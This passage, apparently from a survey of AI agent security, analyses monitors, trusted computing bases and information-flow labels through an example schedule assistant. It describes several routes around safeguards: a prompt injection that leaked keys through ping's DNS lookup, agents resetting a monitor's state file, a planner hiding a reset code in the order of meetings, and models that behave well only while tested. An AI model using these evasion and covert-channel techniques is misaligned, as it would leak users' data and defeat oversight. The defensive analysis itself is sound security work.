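Christodorescu and colleagues recommend that agents have no way to change security settings and that a person approve any change. This restriction has to cover every route to the settings file, including tools that run outside the sandbox, such as Claude Code's file-editing tool. Anything else the monitor reads needs the same protection. If the schedule assistant's two-state monitor keeps its state in an ordinary file, an agent that can change "exposed" back to "clean" can email anyone again.

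### Facts that get lost between checks

A system with several controls can fail even if nobody alters any of them, because a later control may rely on something an earlier one got wrong or left out. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment to a merchant identified by an alias. A policy check approves the alias, and a separate adapter converts it to a bank account number. If the adapter supplies the attacker's account and signs the result, the final check finds a valid signature on a permitted type of payment but can't detect that the account isn't the approved merchant's. The same could happen in the schedule assistant when "my boss" is converted to an email address.

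Zheng and Yang, the founders of the security company ZAST.AI, require evidence for every change along the way:

1. A trusted issuer signs a root grant, which states who requested the task and sets limits on what the agent may do.
2. Each component signs a receipt containing digests of what it received and passed on, together with a list of the fields it changed.
3. A separate trusted party signs evidence for each permitted change. For the payment, a directory attests that the account belongs to the alias.
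4. A verifier checks the whole chain and issues a permit for one exact action.
5. The component that carries out the action checks the permit again, including whether anyone has revoked the grant, and uses it only once.

Each component has a contract that specifies what it needs from earlier components, what it guarantees to later ones, which fields it must preserve and which it may change. A value from an untrusted source, such as the amount on an invoice, also needs a signed release for that exact value and purpose. Zheng and Yang prove that if certain conditions hold, including complete mediation, every protected action in this design has a valid chain of evidence, even if the planner is hostile.

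The guarantee fails if an attacker obtains the key that signs root grants. CONTINUITY checks that no component widens the permissions in the original grant, but it can't detect that the original grant is fraudulent. The attacker can sign a grant that permits the harmful action, and the later signatures and comparisons will all be consistent with it. Stealing the adapter's key is less useful, because the adapter can't issue grants or produce the directory's evidence. The directory is also trusted, so if it gives the wrong account number, CONTINUITY will protect that number from changes until it reaches the bank.

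In tests, none of 2,560 attacks caused a harmful effect with all the controls in place, while 65.6% succeeded against the best of six incomplete combinations. Zheng and Yang generated the attacks from 32 kinds of fault that they had chosen themselves, in four settings with 20 variations each, and used no language model. The tests check whether the program enforces its own rules, as they say, but don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

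### Who can write to each input

A designer can look for unsafe assumptions of this kind with a short procedure:

1. List everything the planner reads before it chooses a call, and everything the monitor reads before it decides.
2. For each item, write down everyone who can change it, including anyone who could get the agent to change it with its own tools.
3. If an outsider is on the list, remove that access or treat the item as untrusted.
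4. Ask the same question about whatever supplies the item, and continue until only trusted components remain.

For the schedule assistant, the first two steps might produce this list:

| Input | Read by | Who may be able to write to it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Planner | The user, and the author of any text they paste |
| Tool descriptions | Planner | The tools' suppliers, at any time unless someone has pinned them |
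| Stored memories | Planner | The agent, and so anyone whose text it reads |
| The boss's address in the contact list | Planner and monitor | The user, and any program that adds contacts automatically |
| The policy file and the monitor's state | Monitor | The administrator, and the agent if it has a file tool that reaches them |
| The key that signs approvals | Monitor | Whoever controls the device or server that stores it |

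The list needs review whenever the agent gains a tool. A policy file that was safe while the agent could only read calendars and send email may become writable once the agent can save attachments.

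## When the planning model itself is not trusted

The schedule assistant's planner can still request the wrong tool call even if the designer has dealt with every item on that list, so that only the administrator can change the policy or the tool descriptions and today's calendar contains only entries from colleagues.

The simplest reason to distrust the planning model is that it makes mistakes. Costa and colleagues note that models do so even when all their data is trusted, for instance by misreading the user's request. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) also considers an attacker who tampers with a saved copy of the model before a company installs it. Training may also have left the model with aims that conflict with its user's.

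*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the software around the model should block a prohibited action whatever caused it. The paper cites one of the 2026 disclosures, in which OpenAI agents under test got past their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. Most defences against prompt injection provide a weaker guarantee, because they assume that the planner was serving its user to begin with.

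### Inside or outside the trusted base

Researchers disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base, and some seem to hold both views. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights and the developer's standing instructions in the base, but in the same passage they call the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything runs.

These statements are consistent if they apply to different guarantees. The weights are outside the trusted computing base for any rule that a monitor fully enforces, but inside it for the accuracy of the schedule.

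In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) put the model outside the trusted base. The model proposes an action from a finite list, a checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter makes the real tool call. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no sequence of model outputs can run an action that is missing from the list or that the checker denies. The proof assumes that the checker is correct and that every action goes through it, so the theorem adds little to its assumptions. But because it covers every possible output, it holds for a worst-case model, although the attackers they describe are outsiders who plant text.

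*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) also treats a model's output as a proposal that separate software must authorise. It excludes language models, summarisers and classifiers from the trusted base, but accepts that some policy decisions may depend on a classifier, such as one that decides whether data is sensitive. If that classifier marks the reset code as public, the rest of the system, working correctly, will apply the rule for public data and release the code. The classifier is therefore trusted under the definition used here, as Zou and colleagues eventually acknowledged about theirs.

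Part of the disagreement arises because some papers describe existing agents while others recommend how to design them. When Christodorescu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the model becomes a central part of the trusted computing base, they were describing how many systems worked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which comes from several of the same institutions and analyses the same eleven attacks, recommends building systems in which the model is not a central part of that base. Costa and colleagues list the model as trusted because one of their two policies depends on it.

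A model moved outside the trusted computing base could also attack it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a hostile process that may make any system call, and the kernel must handle every such call safely. This is harder than resisting an outsider's text, because the model can try many calls and learn from the responses. A larger base gives the model more to attack. Zou and colleagues concede that their base is large and that they have not minimised it. It includes distributed services, kernel modules and language models.

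### A planner that writes to an outsider

The user again asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The calendar contains only the staff meeting and the budget review, both from trusted colleagues. This time the planner decides to send a copy to an outsider as well.

Under plan-then-execute, it writes this plan:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
email.write(____, "outsider@example.net")
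```

The program runs all three calls, because fixing the list in advance protects it only from the calendar.

The dual-model pattern does no better. The planner requests two emails with `$VAR2`, the quarantined model's version of the schedule, as the body, and the controller sends both. The planner can therefore leak the schedule without reading it.

FIDES checks the labels before it sends anything. For the email to the outsider, they are:

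| Part of the call | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The request to send an email | trusted | anyone |
| The outsider's address | trusted | anyone |
| The schedule | trusted | user, boss, Ana |
| Everything combined | trusted | user, boss, Ana |

The trusted-action policy requires the combined label to be trusted. It is, because the planner has read only the user's request and the schedule contains only colleagues' entries, so the email passes. The permitted-flow policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader:

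{outsider} ⊆ {user, boss, Ana}

This is false, so permitted flow blocks the email. The boss is on the list, and his copy passes both checks.

The two policies give different results because trusted action relies on an assumption about the planner and permitted flow does not. Costa and colleagues write that if, in a trusted context, private data goes to someone outside the data's list of readers, the disclosure "can be assumed to be intentional". This follows only if a planner with clean inputs serves its user, which a worst-case planner doesn't.

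In the AgentDojo tests of FIDES, an email could pass by satisfying either trusted action or a version of permitted flow. Under that rule, the outsider would receive the schedule. A designer who wants protection from the planner has to require permitted flow for every message, even when the context is clean.

The planner can still act wrongly within the permitted flows. It could send the schedule to Ana, who is allowed to read it but whom the user didn't mention, or give the boss the wrong time for the budget review. FIDES also labels the user's request as public by default, on the assumption that it contains nothing secret. If the user types a password into the request, the planner can send that password to anyone unless the designer has chosen a stricter label.

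PlanTERS wouldn't detect the email to the outsider, because Dongol's reference agent runs the same plan and sends the same email, so it doesn't count as a leak. Dongol explicitly leaves the planner's correctness out of scope.

Dongol also assumes that the model obeys injections on a fixed schedule. The theorems don't cover a worst-case model that waits until it has found something valuable, or one that tries one tool after another and adapts to the monitor's refusals.

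### What a monitor can enforce

Permitted flow works against a worst-case planner because software can check it one call at a time. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies can be enforced in this way. He considered any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors are both examples. Such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

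1. The policy judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other runs.
2. If the steps so far, τ, are unacceptable, no continuation σ can make the run acceptable: ¬*P*(τ) ⇒ ¬*P*(τσ).
3. Every unacceptable run σ becomes unacceptable after some finite number of steps *i*: ¬*P*(σ) ⇒ ¬*P*(σ[..*i*]).

*P*(σ) means that the run σ is acceptable, and σ[..*i*] is its first *i* steps. Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property, which in effect requires that a particular bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. He represents this policy as a two-state machine, much like the schedule assistant's monitor.

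A policy fails the third condition if it requires something good to happen eventually. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until it has delivered the service, but can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, if an agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket, a worst-case model can open a ticket and then do nothing, so the monitor has no step to refuse.

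CaMeLoT can check a rule like this because it examines the planner's whole program before running it, and Schneider's result doesn't apply to mechanisms that do so. But an agent in the ordinary loop has no program to examine. The practical answer may be to have other software escalate any ticket left open for a day, though that software would then be doing the agent's job.

Policies about information flow fail the first condition. If the agent loads a news page only when the user's calendar shows a job interview, a monitor that observes the page load can't determine from that run alone whether anything has leaked, because that depends on what the agent would have done with a different calendar.

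A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, such as one that blocks all web requests after the agent has read the calendar. Schneider warns that a stricter policy also forbids harmless runs, and the strictest policy permits no runs.

Even under a perfectly enforced safety property, a worst-case model can produce any run that the policy permits, subject to how the tools respond. A designer therefore has to judge the policy by the most harmful run it permits, not by what the agent usually does.

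An old flaw in Claude Code, described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, illustrates the difference. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites but allowed `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. Before `ping` contacts a computer by name, the system looks up its address. Hostile instructions in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and put them in that name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server. Most uses of `ping` are harmless, which is presumably why it needed no approval. But the permissions had always allowed this leak, and a worst-case model could have caused it without the hostile instructions.

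### Leaks through permitted actions

The `ping` attack is a recent case of a problem that Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described for shared computers. A customer runs a service, which is a program that somebody else wrote, on private data. Even if the customer's system blocks all unauthorised access, the service can still do harm in two ways. It may do its job badly, or it may pass the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing these leaks the confinement problem, and he sorted the possible routes into three groups:

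- Storage channels are files or other stored data that the service can change and its owner can observe. Even a service that can only read a file may be able to send a message by repeatedly opening and closing it, if its owner can detect when the file is locked.
- Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount.
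- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how heavily the service loads the computer.

Each of these has a counterpart in the schedule assistant, where a worst-case model could leave a note in a shared calendar, hide something in the wording of an authorised email or choose when to send it.

Lampson's remedies are hard to apply to agents. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, but many agents have long-term memory. Any program it calls must itself be trusted or confined, and for an agent that would include every tool and every other agent it uses. Zhang, for example, doesn't claim that Agent libOS can prevent an approved recipient from forwarding data after delivery.

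For the legitimate and covert channels that remain, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer decides what the service puts into the channel. Suppose the schedule contains eight meetings and goes to an accomplice who is allowed to read all of them. The meetings can appear in 8! = 40,320 orders, more than the 10,000 possible four-digit reset codes, so a planner that knows the code can send it by choosing the order. A search of the email for the code will find nothing. If ordinary software sorts the meetings by time, the planner cannot choose their order.

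Labels would also stop this leak if the planner had to read the code first, because everything it wrote afterwards would carry the code's label. They wouldn't cover the email's timing. To mask that, the surrounding software would have to send messages at fixed times and treat every other channel similarly. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system. Where masking is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry. L3M's ledger of secret bits applies a similar idea to agents.

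A correct monitor doesn't remove covert channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, which concerns computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy, explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. It adds that malicious users cleared for secret data don't need a covert channel to compromise it. By the same reasoning, a planner that is allowed to email anyone can leak a secret directly, without encoding it in the order of meetings.

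It therefore makes sense to close the obvious routes first. Covert channels also require a receiver who can decode the message, so they matter mainly if someone has tampered with the model or if it is cooperating with another agent. A model that has simply made a mistake is much more likely to send the schedule openly to the wrong John Doe.

### How much can rest on evidence about the model

Limits strict enough for a worst-case planner can leave an agent unable to do much useful work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving an agent more access so that it performs better and restricting it to what the task needs. Lampson likewise found total isolation impractical, even for ordinary programs. This supports the view that security has to depend partly on evidence about how the model behaves.

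Researchers who put the model outside the trusted base accept some of this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that a robust and well-behaved model reduces the burden on other defences, as long as security doesn't rely on the model alone. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which prevents forbidden actions, from overall safety. Their design provides only authorisation security, because someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful message.

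Designers have few options for dealing with harms within the permitted actions. No rule about recipients can ensure that the schedule is accurate. Lampson likewise saw no general technical solution "short of program certification" for a service that does its job badly. Nobody can certify a language model in the way that researchers proved seL4 correct, so evidence of its reliability has to come from tests and from experience with the model in use.

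The value of that evidence depends on the threat. Tests on realistic tasks can give a fair estimate of how often a model makes ordinary mistakes. They are less useful for detecting tampering, because an attacker may have trained the model to misbehave only when it receives a phrase that the testers never try. They are least useful for detecting a model that works against its user and can recognise a test, because it could behave well until the test is over.

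Lampson also noticed that when a service does its job badly, the customer has the incorrect output as evidence and can demand compensation, whereas a data leak usually leaves no sign. Hard limits therefore seem most valuable for leaks and irreversible actions, while testing and later correction are more acceptable for mistakes that people will notice.

Reliable records make later correction easier. *Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, a small kernel for agents that treats the model as untrusted and keeps a log designed to reveal tampering. The design relies on the log instead of the agent's account of what it did, but it also assumes that the kernel is correct, which its developers have yet to prove. Such a log would show that the assistant had written to an outsider, but only after the schedule had been sent, and it wouldn't show that a meeting time was wrong.

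For the schedule assistant, this division would mean enforcing the list of permitted readers on every message, however well the planner had performed in tests. The accuracy of the schedule would depend on the planner's record and on the boss reporting errors after he arrived at a meeting at the wrong time.
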